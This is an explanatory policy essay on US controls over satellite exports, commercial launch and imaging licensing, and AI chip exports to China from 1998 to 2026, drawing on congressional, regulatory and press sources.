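In April 1998 the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation, according to *China*, an earlier report for Congress (Kan 1998). That June the House set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. Burris names the Cox Committee's recommendations as one cause of the law that followed, but Congress passed the law before the committee finished. President Clinton signed it on 17 October 1998, and the committee published its report in May 1999. The report described cases in which China had stolen or illegally obtained sensitive American technology.

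That year's defence authorization act, *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999*, transferred "all satellites and related items" on the Commerce Control List to the Munitions List. The scandal was about China, but the transfer applied equally to satellites sold to Canada or France. The State Department (1999) put it into effect on 15 March 1999. Another law that year, *Public Law 106-65, National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2000*, required the Defense Department to help write a plan for protecting technology before a satellite could go to certain foreign launch sites.

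According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2003), by October 2003 sanctions had also barred satellite exports to China for two years, and China had carried out no commercial satellite launches since 2000.

### Did the strict rules cost American makers their market?

In the mid-2000s a large communications satellite cost between $200 million and $500 million, and five companies, three of them American, dominated the business. The American companies needed approval under the ITAR to discuss technical performance with a foreign customer, to arrange insurance, usually in London, and to get help from foreign ground operators. They needed further approval to ship the satellite to a foreign launch site. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, an essay from 2006, reports that Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European firm Astrium in 2003 instead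 of from Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared delays. Telesat of Canada also chose Astrium for one of its satellites because it was tired of the paperwork.

The rules also gave European makers a selling point. Even one part from the Munitions List gave Washington a say over a foreign satellite. From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space marketed an "ITAR-free" satellite, meaning one with no such parts, which customers could launch from China without US permission. In 2010 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, complained that such marketing was drawing away customers and some of the best engineers.

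Critics commonly claim that American satellite makers lost their lead because of the rules. Most of the evidence is about market share. The Space Review used figures for commercial communications satellites. A 2007 Air Force Research Laboratory study, which Hoffner discusses, covered satellite manufacturing as a whole. Hoffner extended the comparison with later figures from the Satellite Industry Association.

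| Source | What it measures | Earlier US share | Later US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Review | Commercial communications satellites | 83%, average before 1999 | 50%, by the mid-2000s |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, cited by Hoffner | World satellite manufacturing | 63%, 1996–1998 | 41%, 2002–2005 |
| Satellite Industry Association, cited by Hoffner | World satellite manufacturing revenue, counted in the year of launch | Near the pre-1999 level by 2009 | 69%, 2013 |

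Companies surveyed for the Air Force study said licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 1 percent of all American space revenue. The Space Review estimated that satellite makers had lost between $2.5 billion and $6 billion since 1999. Half or more of that was Chinese business, and some of it was probably lost because of the sanctions rather than the Munitions List. The survey answers came from companies with an interest in looser rules.

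Hoffner thinks people often overstate the effect of ITAR-free satellites. His best evidence is that the American share was back near its old level by 2009 and reached a record in 2013, when the United States still classed satellites as munitions. Satellites usually launch at least three years after they are ordered, so even the record year reflected orders placed under the strict rules. The telecommunications crash, which bankrupted the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar, probably also contributed to the low share of the early 2000s. The Space Review also mentions the crash, but adds that it hurt American makers more than their rivals.

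The delay between order and launch also makes it unlikely that ITAR-free satellites caused the early decline. The first was launched in April 2005, so by this measure they had brought in almost no revenue in the years when the American share was lowest. They also contained more American parts than their makers claimed. Thales Alenia Space took over Alcatel's range, and the State Department found that its most profitable ITAR-free model, the Spacebus 4000, had always contained controlled parts for which American suppliers had neglected to get licences. By 2013 Thales had dropped the whole range.

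Some of this argument goes too far. An operator that bought a Spacebus to avoid American licensing was still a customer lost to American manufacturers, whatever was inside the satellite. Arabsat and Telesat bought from Astrium rather than Alcatel, so sales of ITAR-free satellites leave out some of the business lost because of the rules. A figure for all satellite manufacturing can also hide lost exports if it includes satellites that American firms built for their own government. The Space Review's narrower measure is more relevant, but it ends around the worst years, so it can't show whether the commercial share recovered.

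Burris was also sceptical of the usual account. He asked whether the industry was burdened by the rules, opportunistic in complaining about them, or both. He noted that other countries had their own reasons to build satellites, including pride, profit and independence from the United States. But he found few if any unequivocal supporters of the existing system, and the debate was mostly about how much harm it did.

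American satellite makers probably lost some sales and a good deal of time because of the export rules, especially in the early 2000s. The evidence that they lost the market because of the rules is much weaker.

### Why reform took an act of Congress

The rules lasted until 2014 even though almost nobody seems to have fully supported them. Much of the reason is legal. The executive branch had loosened the encryption rules on its own authority, but no president could do the same for satellites after 1998, because a statute put them on the Munitions List. Burris lists six attempts in Congress from 2000 onward to change the rules for satellites or for defence exports generally, none of which took satellites off the list.

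The Obama administration began a wider review of the export lists in August 2009. Congress returned authority over satellites to the president in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2013, which Obama signed in January 2013. Defense Daily's *Congress Moves To Relax Commercial Satellite Export Controls* described the bill as repealing a section of the 1998 law. SpaceNews reported that to remove an item from the Munitions List, the president had to determine that doing so was in the national security interest and notify Congress. An effective ban on exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism stayed in place.

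Hoffner thinks the ban on China did more to make reform possible than the complaints about ITAR-free rivals did. Kevin Wolf, a Commerce official who worked on the reform, later recalled that the ban was a legal condition of any change. No American content, however insignificant, could go to China, even inside another country's satellite. Hoffner also credits falling defence budgets and a growing commercial market. Hoffner seems right about the politics. With the ban in place, lawmakers could vote for looser rules without being blamed for the next leak to China, and most of the customers who had wanted ITAR-free satellites to use Chinese rockets gained nothing.

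A security failure reversed the liberalization of satellite exports after about three years. Because Congress wrote the stricter rule into law, it lasted for more than a decade after most of the people affected wanted it changed. Foreign competition added to the pressure for reform, as it had with encryption, but officials who accepted the argument had no power to change the rule. Encryption's history can suggest that strong enough commercial demand leads to permanent liberalization, but encryption had no comparable scandal, and no statute fixed its place on a list.

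One case can't show how often this happens, but the Arms Control Association points to a second reversal from the same period. Clinton eased export controls on high-performance computers in 1996, and Congress later tightened them, also through a defence bill.

### What is still on the Munitions List

The State and Commerce departments published their new satellite rules in May 2014, and the transfer to the Commerce Control List took effect that November. It covered commercial communications satellites, some imaging satellites and tens of thousands of parts, according to the Satellite Industry Association's *Export Control Reform*. These items were still more restricted than ordinary commercial goods, because Commerce put them in a special series of entries that kept the arms embargo on China.

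Launch vehicles stayed on the Munitions List, in the same category as guided missiles, torpedoes and bombs. An American company can fly its own rocket under a launch licence, but it generally needs the State Department's permission before showing the design to a foreign engineer. The State Department's rule in the Federal Register (2014) also dealt with two services in that category: fitting a satellite to its rocket and analysing a failed launch, the kind of help that got Hughes and Loral into trouble. Many of the more sensitive spacecraft also remain on the list.

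The next large revision came in October 2024, when the two departments issued four rules, which the law firm Akin Gump summarized in *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* (2024). Two of them changed the law:

- Certain spacecraft and related items no longer needed a licence for Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom.
- Certain spacecraft parts no longer needed one for more than thirty allied countries, though the spacecraft themselves still did.

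The other two rules were only proposals. The State Department proposed giving up control of satellites that can dock with or service other spacecraft, but keeping control of any that can grab another spacecraft without its cooperation. Both departments proposed exemptions for space tourism and some NASA programmes. These exemptions were still proposals in February 2026 (Mannino and Perry, 2026, *U.S. space export controls*). By then a separate exemption had reduced ITAR licensing for defence trade with Australia and the United Kingdom.

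Rocket exports are also restricted by the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among governments to limit the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Its members are supposed to presume against exporting the most capable systems, but can approve an export when they have good reason. In CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, published in August 2026, Sean Wilson, a former White House space official, writes that the United States for decades treated this presumption as a flat refusal, even for close allies. The Biden administration loosened the policy in a classified memorandum, as Defense Daily reported in *Biden Memo Offers More Flexibility for Launch Vehicles, UAS*.

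Wilson complains that these high-level changes have barely affected the regulations that companies have to follow. He criticizes the State Department because its 2024 proposal set limits on technologies such as radar imaging with little regard for what foreign firms already sell. He adds that foreign makers are again advertising ITAR-free products. He gives no sales figures, so it is hard to tell whether the label attracts more business now than it did in the 2000s.

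In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent another space rule to the White House budget office for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). On 20 August the White House issued *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), which gives State and Commerce 120 days to update their export controls so that American companies can sell more space transportation technology to "allies and partners". Even Canada's position is unsettled until that mid-December deadline, according to Boucher's *U.S. space transportation policy leaves Canada's export status open* (2026). On 1 October the State Department proposed removing some items from the Munitions List, but according to Legal 500's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule* (2026), those items are in four categories other than the ones for launch vehicles and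 spacecraft.

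## Rocket launches and satellite imaging: private operation under licence

Export rules govern which foreigners may have American rockets and satellites. A company that only wants to launch its own rocket from Florida, or to sell pictures taken from orbit, needs a different kind of permission. The United States never required this kind of permission for encryption within the country.

### The treaty and the 1984 Act

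The United States has to regulate private spaceflight because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each member country responsible for what its companies do in space. Weeden and Woodburn (2024) point out in *Space Regulatory Reform Is a Wicked Problem Still Worth Tackling* that few other industries come with an international obligation to regulate them. The treaty requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities, so a country must keep monitoring them after approving them. The treaty and a 1972 convention also make the launching country liable for damage abroad. If a private American rocket fell on a town in another country, that country could claim compensation from the US government.

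The treaty lets each government choose its method of supervision. In 1983 President Reagan directed federal agencies to encourage private rockets, and in October 1984 Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the Act requires the Department of Transportation both to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches and to protect public safety, property, national security and foreign policy. An office inside the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has carried out both duties since 1995.

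American citizens and companies need a launch licence even when they launch from another country. The government does not need one for launches it carries out for itself.

### What an application involves

A company first has to consult the FAA about what its application should contain. Once the agency accepts the application, it has 180 days to approve or deny it, but can pause this period while waiting for missing information.

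In the policy review, the FAA asks the Defense and State Departments, among others, whether the launch would harm national security or foreign policy, or break a treaty. The payload review covers similar questions about the cargo, but excludes the government's own satellites and those that the Commerce Department or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already regulates. An environmental review assesses the operation's effects on its surroundings. The company must also agree with air traffic controllers on how they will close airspace for the flight.

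The safety review takes the most work. It checks that the risk to the public stays within a fixed limit. The FAA does not try to ensure that the rocket succeeds, and leaves the company's customers and investors to decide how many lost rockets and satellites they will tolerate.

### The limit on risk to the public

*Safety Requirements*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets the limits. For each launch, the expected number of casualties among the public must not exceed 1 in 10,000, which means that ten thousand flights of the same mission should seriously injure or kill no more than one person on average. The risk to any one member of the public must not exceed 1 in a million. The company must also keep aircraft out of a large enough area that the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft is no more than 1 in a million.

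A simplified calculation has three inputs:

*expected casualties = chance of a break-up × area in which debris would hurt someone × people per square kilometre*

Suppose a rocket has a 1 percent chance of breaking up over land. The pieces would hurt anyone standing in a combined area of 0.002 square kilometres, about a third of a football pitch, and would fall at random over a region with 10 people per square kilometre. A break-up would cause 0.002 × 10 = 0.02 casualties on average. Multiplying by the 1 percent chance gives 0.0002 expected casualties per launch, twice the limit.

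The company could move its flight path over emptier land, with 2 people per square kilometre. A break-up would then cause 0.004 casualties on average, and the average per launch would fall to 0.00004, less than half the limit.

This flight path would still have to pass another test, meant for accidents that are unlikely but could hurt many people. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average in areas the company doesn't control, a low chance of failure is not enough, and the company must normally be able to end the flight before the rocket reaches people or show that the rocket has proved reliable enough. The figure in this example is 0.004, so the company would probably have to fit a flight-abort system.

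A real application adds up the risks from many kinds of failure over the whole flight, including explosions and toxic gas as well as falling debris. The method works only if engineers can estimate each input, and nobody has a comparable calculation for the harm a frontier model might do. Even for rockets, the chance of failure is the least reliable input, because a new design has no flight record and its builder has to estimate from the histories of other rockets.

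### Insurance and the government's share

A licensed company must also be able to pay for the damage it might cause. The FAA sets the amount by calculating a "maximum probable loss", which eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines as the largest loss reasonably expected from the activity. The calculation leaves out worse but less likely accidents. It counts only losses with a probability of at least 1 in 10 million for claims by third parties, and at least 1 in 100,000 for damage to government property.

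The company then buys insurance up to the maximum probable loss, or shows that it can pay in some other way. The rules require at most $500 million of cover for outsiders' claims and $100 million for government property, and less if the market does not offer that much at a reasonable price.

The government has offered to pay outsiders' claims above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars (roughly $4 billion in 2026 prices). The table uses an example in which the FAA has set the maximum probable loss for outsiders' claims at $200 million.

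| Successful claims by outsiders | Insurer pays | Government may pay | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $150 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $900 million | $200 million | $700 million | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $200 million | About $4 billion | About $800 million |

Before the government pays, the company must give prompt notice of large claims, the FAA must approve any settlement, the President must send Congress a compensation plan, and Congress must approve it. The offer does not protect anyone whose wilful misconduct caused the damage. The offer was due to lapse in September 2025, but SpaceNews reported that negotiators had included an extension to September 2028 in the December 2024 defence bill.

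Companies that take part in a launch must also give up most claims against one another, regardless of fault. If a rocket explodes with a customer's satellite on board, the customer generally can't sue the launch company for the loss. This keeps a failed launch from leading to years of lawsuits among suppliers.

The share of the risk that taxpayers bear depends on a calculation that the FAA has not fully justified. In 2015 Congress required the agency to evaluate its method. *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the evaluation did not fully meet that requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FAA had not fully assessed the probability thresholds that divide the risk between companies and the government. If the thresholds leave out too many rare accidents, companies buy too little insurance and taxpayers bear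 more of the risk. The GAO's recommendations were still open in June 2025.

### Passengers

People who buy a seat on a spacecraft get much less protection than people on the ground. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from writing most passenger safety rules for eight years, so that companies could gain experience first. Operators must tell passengers about the risks, and passengers fly at their own risk.

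Congress has repeatedly extended this "learning period". SpaceNews reported that the December 2024 bill would continue it to the end of 2027, although the House science committee had backed an extension to 2031. The industry argues that it still hasn't flown enough people to know what good rules would look like. The FAA wants the limit to expire, and notes that it would then need several years to write the rules. The industry's argument was stronger in 2004. Congress now renews the moratorium whenever it is about to end, and the renewals have little to do with how much anyone has learned.

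### Part 450

Until 2021, the FAA had four sets of rules for different kinds of launch and reentry. The rules for expendable rockets prescribed methods in detail, while those for reusable vehicles were so general that companies could not tell how to comply. In March 2021 the agency began replacing all four with a single rule, known as Part 450.

Part 450 is "performance-based", meaning that it sets the result a company must achieve, such as the casualty limit, and lets the company propose how to show that it will do so. The FAA publishes examples of acceptable methods, but companies do not have to use them. One licence can now cover a family of vehicles, many flights and several launch sites. Companies with older licences had five years to switch, and in March 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that all licensing took place under Part 450. By then it had issued 14 licences under the rule.

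Companies had asked for flexible rules but soon complained about the process of getting approved under them. When a rule doesn't prescribe a method, each applicant has to persuade officials that its method is sound, and officials need enough expertise to judge it. Dave Cavossa, president of the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, told a House committee in 2024 that the consultation before an application was "an endless back-and-forth process" that had lasted years for some companies. FAA officials blamed the delays on unfamiliar vehicles and incomplete applications, and expected them to shrink. They later pointed to Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket, which got its licence in 114 days.

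By June 2025 the FAA had decided nine applications under Part 450, approving eight and denying one. Two of the approvals took longer than 180 days. This is a decent record for the formal review, and it fits the prediction that a firm that meets the conditions can expect approval. But the figures don't cover the consultation Cavossa complained about, which happens before the 180 days begin. The Congressional Research Service found no analysis of how long that stage takes on average.

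New licences are also a small part of the FAA's licensing work. The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026) reports that over five years the agency received 17 new applications and 179 requests to modify a licence. Six modifications to one licence took 10,747 hours of staff time, or almost 1,800 hours each. A company that redesigns its rocket between test flights therefore negotiates with the FAA almost continuously. A shortage of officials can delay a launch, which gives launch companies a reason to lobby for a bigger regulator, something companies rarely do. In 2023 a SpaceX vice-president, William Gerstenmaier, asked the Senate to double the licensing office's funding.

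### Satellite imaging and the 2020 rules

The government licenses private imaging satellites because of what their pictures might reveal, such as where troops are gathering, and not because they endanger people below as a falling rocket does. In 1992 Congress authorized the Secretary of Commerce to license them, and the Secretary gave the job to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

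Weeden and Woodburn write that the early licences restricted the quality and type of images companies could take, and the places they could photograph. The rules also kept companies from selling radar images or photographing other objects in space. Companies found the restrictions hard to understand and had almost no way to challenge them. Foreign competitors faced few such limits, so some kinds of image were available only from foreign sellers.

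President Trump ordered a review in 2018. NOAA's first draft, in 2019, sorted satellites into two categories by risk, and many companies replied that it did not go far enough. The final rule of May 2020 instead sorts satellites into three tiers by whether a customer can get comparable images elsewhere.

| Tier | Who else can supply comparable images | What the licence requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sellers outside the American licensing system | A few basic conditions |
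| 2 | Only other American licence holders | Standard conditions, including obedience to orders to stop imaging |
| 3 | Nobody | The standard conditions, plus temporary ones written for that satellite system |

Suppose an American company builds a satellite that can measure heat given off by the ground in finer detail than any other on the market. Its system goes into tier 3, and the Defense Department may ask for special limits on what the company can sell. If a foreign company starts selling equally detailed images a year later, the American system drops to a lower tier and the limits end. If no rival appears, the limits should still end within three years.

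In August 2023 NOAA announced that it had removed 39 temporary conditions because they had reached the three-year limit. It extended a few others at the Defense Department's request. Weeden and Woodburn consider the rule a rare success in space regulation, and add that Ukraine has benefited from some of the newly permitted images in its war against Russia.

Foreign availability matters much more here than it did in the encryption dispute. Clinton's 1996 order let officials keep their controls even when foreign companies sold the same product, whereas the imaging rule automatically loosens restrictions when a foreign product is available. The weakness of the imaging rule is that the government loses some control over its own companies' images whenever a foreign company catches up, even if the images are just as dangerous as before. Outsiders can't easily tell how much harm this has done, because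 the people who could measure it work with classified information.

### Shutter control

The government can also order a licence holder to stop taking or distributing images of an area while the images would threaten national security or foreign policy. The Clinton administration adopted this emergency power, known as shutter control, as policy in 1994. Under the 2020 rule, such an order is a "limited-operations directive" and applies to tiers 2 and 3. In tier 1 it would achieve little, because customers could buy similar images from someone else.

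No formal use of this power became public between 1994 and the 2020 rule. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency found it easier to buy exclusive rights to the images that Space Imaging, an American company, took of the area. Critics called this "chequebook shutter control". The purchase kept the pictures off the market for about two months without an order that a news organization could challenge in court as a prior restraint, the objection Bernstein raised against the encryption rules.

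The government can also restrict access to images it has already paid for. In March 2025 it temporarily suspended Ukraine's accounts on a federal service that distributes commercial satellite images. The government was acting as a customer, and no satellite had to stop taking photographs.

Congress itself has imposed one lasting restriction, a 1996 law that forbids American companies to sell images of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. For years officials set the limit at 2 metres, so the smallest visible detail was about that wide. In 2020 they reduced it to 40 centimetres because foreign companies were already selling sharper pictures.

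### Gaps between the agencies

A company with an imaging satellite may deal with the FAA for the launch, NOAA for the camera and the FCC for the radio link, and with the State or Commerce Department if it hires foreign engineers. For newer activities, such as running a private space station, repairing satellites or mining an asteroid, no agency has explicit responsibility. *Clearing the Path to Mission Authorization* (2025), a position paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, accepts that the government meets its treaty duty for these activities. But the government does this without a defined process, so each company has to find its own way through the agencies.

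The Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations tried to fill this gap, but Congress passed none of their proposals. The Biden plan would have divided the work between the Transportation and Commerce Departments. Industry opposed it, partly because the FAA was already struggling with launch licences. In August 2026 NOAA's Office of Space Commerce invited companies to try a simpler approval process, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Space Dominance* (2026).

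The AIAA wants one agency in charge, a presumption that it will approve each mission, and automatic approval if it misses a deadline. Having one agency in charge would clearly help. Automatic approval is riskier, because an understaffed office would let through missions that nobody had finished checking.

### A regulator that promotes its industry

Other critics think that the FAA already grants licences too easily. Its licensing office has a legal duty to promote the companies it regulates, and one of them, SpaceX, dominates its work. By mid-2025 SpaceX had made 494 licensed launches, while Rocket Lab, in second place, had made 64. A senior FAA official said that the office spent 80 percent of its overtime on SpaceX, which is also a major government supplier.

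The best evidence for this criticism concerns Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. In its 2022 approval, the FAA predicted that test flights would have only minor effects on air traffic. ProPublica's *How Elon Musk’s SpaceX Rockets Put Passenger Planes at Risk* found that three of the five Starships launched in 2025 exploded at unexpected points, and two of them dropped burning debris over busy air routes. Controllers had to clear airspace with little or no warning. One plane with 283 people aboard ran so low on fuel that its pilot declared an emergency and crossed a debris zone to land.

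The FAA can suspend a licence when public safety requires it, but ProPublica found that neither the agency nor the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, tried to do so. The FAA did make SpaceX investigate the failures and closed a larger area for a later flight. The agency told ProPublica that a catastrophe is "extremely improbable" because it limits the number of aircraft exposed to debris.

These events show that the FAA accepted a good deal of risk from an experimental rocket. Officials may have done so because they favoured SpaceX or because they believed their own calculations. Outsiders can't easily check, because neither the company nor the agencies have released the data on where the debris fell. Fines are unlikely to discipline a company of this size. In 2024 the FAA proposed penalties of $633,009 against SpaceX for allegedly breaking licence conditions on two launches.

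### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has mostly sided with the companies. In an August 2025 executive order, it told agencies to speed up space licensing. In January 2026, the FAA withdrew a proposed rule that would have limited the debris that rocket upper stages leave in orbit (FAA, *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages*, 2026).

On 30 July 2026 the FAA proposed to waive requirements of 13 laws for space licences. Holland & Knight's *Cleared For Launch* (2026) lists the laws, which include the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Water Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes agencies study environmental effects before they approve a project. Flying's *Environmentalists Condemn ‘Obscene’ FAA Space Licensing Proposal* reports that environmental groups oppose the plan. The FCC has also been narrowing its space reviews. Morgan Lewis'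 *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) describes a shared approach in which each agency considers only the interests Congress specifically assigned to it.

The White House's August 2026 policy on space transportation aims for a capacity of 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030. American companies made 217 commercial launches in 2025. In October, the FAA proposed five changes to Part 450 to help reach the target, as set out in ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026). Most are about paperwork. For example, companies would file electronically and submit some safety information once instead of repeating it for each part of the analysis. Another change would let them leave out hypothetical people when calculating blast damage and count only places where people could actually be.

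Three more proposals followed on 5 November, and these deal more directly with safety requirements. According to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, one would let operators switch off the flight-abort system during certain phases of a mission, and another would clarify when they must end a flight. The third would let them account for a spacecraft breaking apart when they estimate how many people an uncontrolled reentry could hurt, which could make the safety limits easier to meet without changing them. The public can comment until 9 December. The law firm Wiley, in its alert *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), expects a much larger overhaul of the licensing rules in 2027.

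## Controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The US government first used export controls against foreign AI by restricting the chips that train and run the models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones and relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make them. The chips are on the Commerce Control List, so BIS decides who abroad may have them.

### From denial to paid permission

On 7 October 2022, BIS began to require licences for sales of advanced computing chips to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. BIS later said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy such chips and to make its own for military use. Like the encryption rules of the 1990s, the controls set technical limits, and a company could design a product to fit just inside them. One limit was on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections for Chinese customers.

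BIS closed that gap in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new rule replaced the connection-speed limit with one on performance density (processing power relative to the chip's area). BIS also extended the licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop sellers from routing chips to China through them. Exporters now needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) still gave the purpose as keeping China from using such technology to modernize its armed forces.

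Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that it could sell to China under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company, in an is-informed letter, that it needed a licence for the H20 too. By July officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from AI chip sales in China in return. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* attributes the arrangement to Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive.

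In December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January. BIS had presumed that it would deny such applications, and now it would consider each on its merits if the exporter certified, among other things, that:

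- American customers would not have to wait longer for their own orders.
- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau would not exceed half of what American customers received.
- An independent American laboratory would test chips from every shipment in the United States before it left.
- The Chinese buyer would screen its own customers, so that unauthorized ones could not use the chips remotely.

The testing condition also let the government collect money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that they face a 25 percent tariff on entry. Chips shipped to China from any other country do not qualify for the lenient review. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government used an import tariff.

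Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then restricted H200 imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation, about 2 percent of its revenue. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Washington still bans exports of Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

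### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip can rent time on one in another country, such as Malaysia, and use it over the internet. BIS had advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips.

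On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to restrict this business, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives a company from a restricted country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip that companies widely used to train models from 2023, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

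*TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800*

*H100s needed to reach the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760*

A cluster at the licensing threshold is very small. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan for worldwide chip licensing that BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much processing power without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The threshold counts processing power rather than chips, so it takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it, about 330 in the case of Nvidia's B200.

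A customer counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Suppose a Singapore firm with a parent in Beijing rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand. Neither order reaches the threshold alone, but if the two sites work together as one system, the rule counts all 900 chips. They come to about 14.2 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence. If the firm's parent were in Tokyo, its chips would not count towards the threshold unless it was training models for a Chinese company or supplying them to one.

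The supplier has to find all this out. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about who owns its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely to end up with prohibited users. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month.

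Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. National Law Review (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule later if their owner starts renting them to such a company.

The legal basis for controlling remote access to chips is uncertain. BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which passed the House but did not become law. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that the bureau thought it needed new powers. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered a Chinese company that used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and says that violators should report themselves. This position will surprise companies that relied on the bureau's earlier advice.

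### How much computing power China gets anyway

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a newsletter analysis of the rule, gives the best recent estimates. It estimates that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share was a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. The newsletter calls these figures illustrative, and in April it put the overall share at more than a third. Most of the overseas capacity it could trace to likely Chinese tenants was at three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

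Smuggling is harder to measure. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 smuggled chips would supply 7 percent of China's advanced computing power and rented chips nearly a third, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Individual cases suggest the trade is large. The US government has confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that some of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. A former OpenAI researcher cited by ChinaTalk found signs that four Chinese laboratories had built six leading models using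 Blackwell chips, which the laboratories could only have rented or smuggled.

Chinese chip designers also depend partly on foreign factories. The November rule makes it harder for those factories to certify for themselves that a Chinese design falls outside the controls. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and some phone makers. Many of the phone chips will probably get approval eventually, so the lasting effect on AI is unclear.

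ChinaTalk estimates that every 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule actually stops would set back China's supply for advanced training by just over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would set it back by more than five months. The gap between American and Chinese models would probably grow by less, because Chinese laboratories can imitate or steal American work.

Difficulties with enforcement could weaken the rule considerably. It exempts computing power used only for recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users. The largest data-centre operator in Johor gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, and BIS will have to find out whether the chips are used to recommend videos or to train models. The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia.

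### Lewis's argument from earlier controls

James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that controls like these have failed repeatedly since the 1980s. In his account, satellite controls led Europeans to build their own components while China improved its rockets anyway, and foreign software companies were displacing American ones until Washington eased its controls on encryption. He cites similar failures in machine tools, computers, imaging satellites and drones. He says officials underestimated how quickly other countries would find substitutes, and American companies lost business with little effect on the rival's armed forces. He expects chip controls to leave China with a stronger chip industry.

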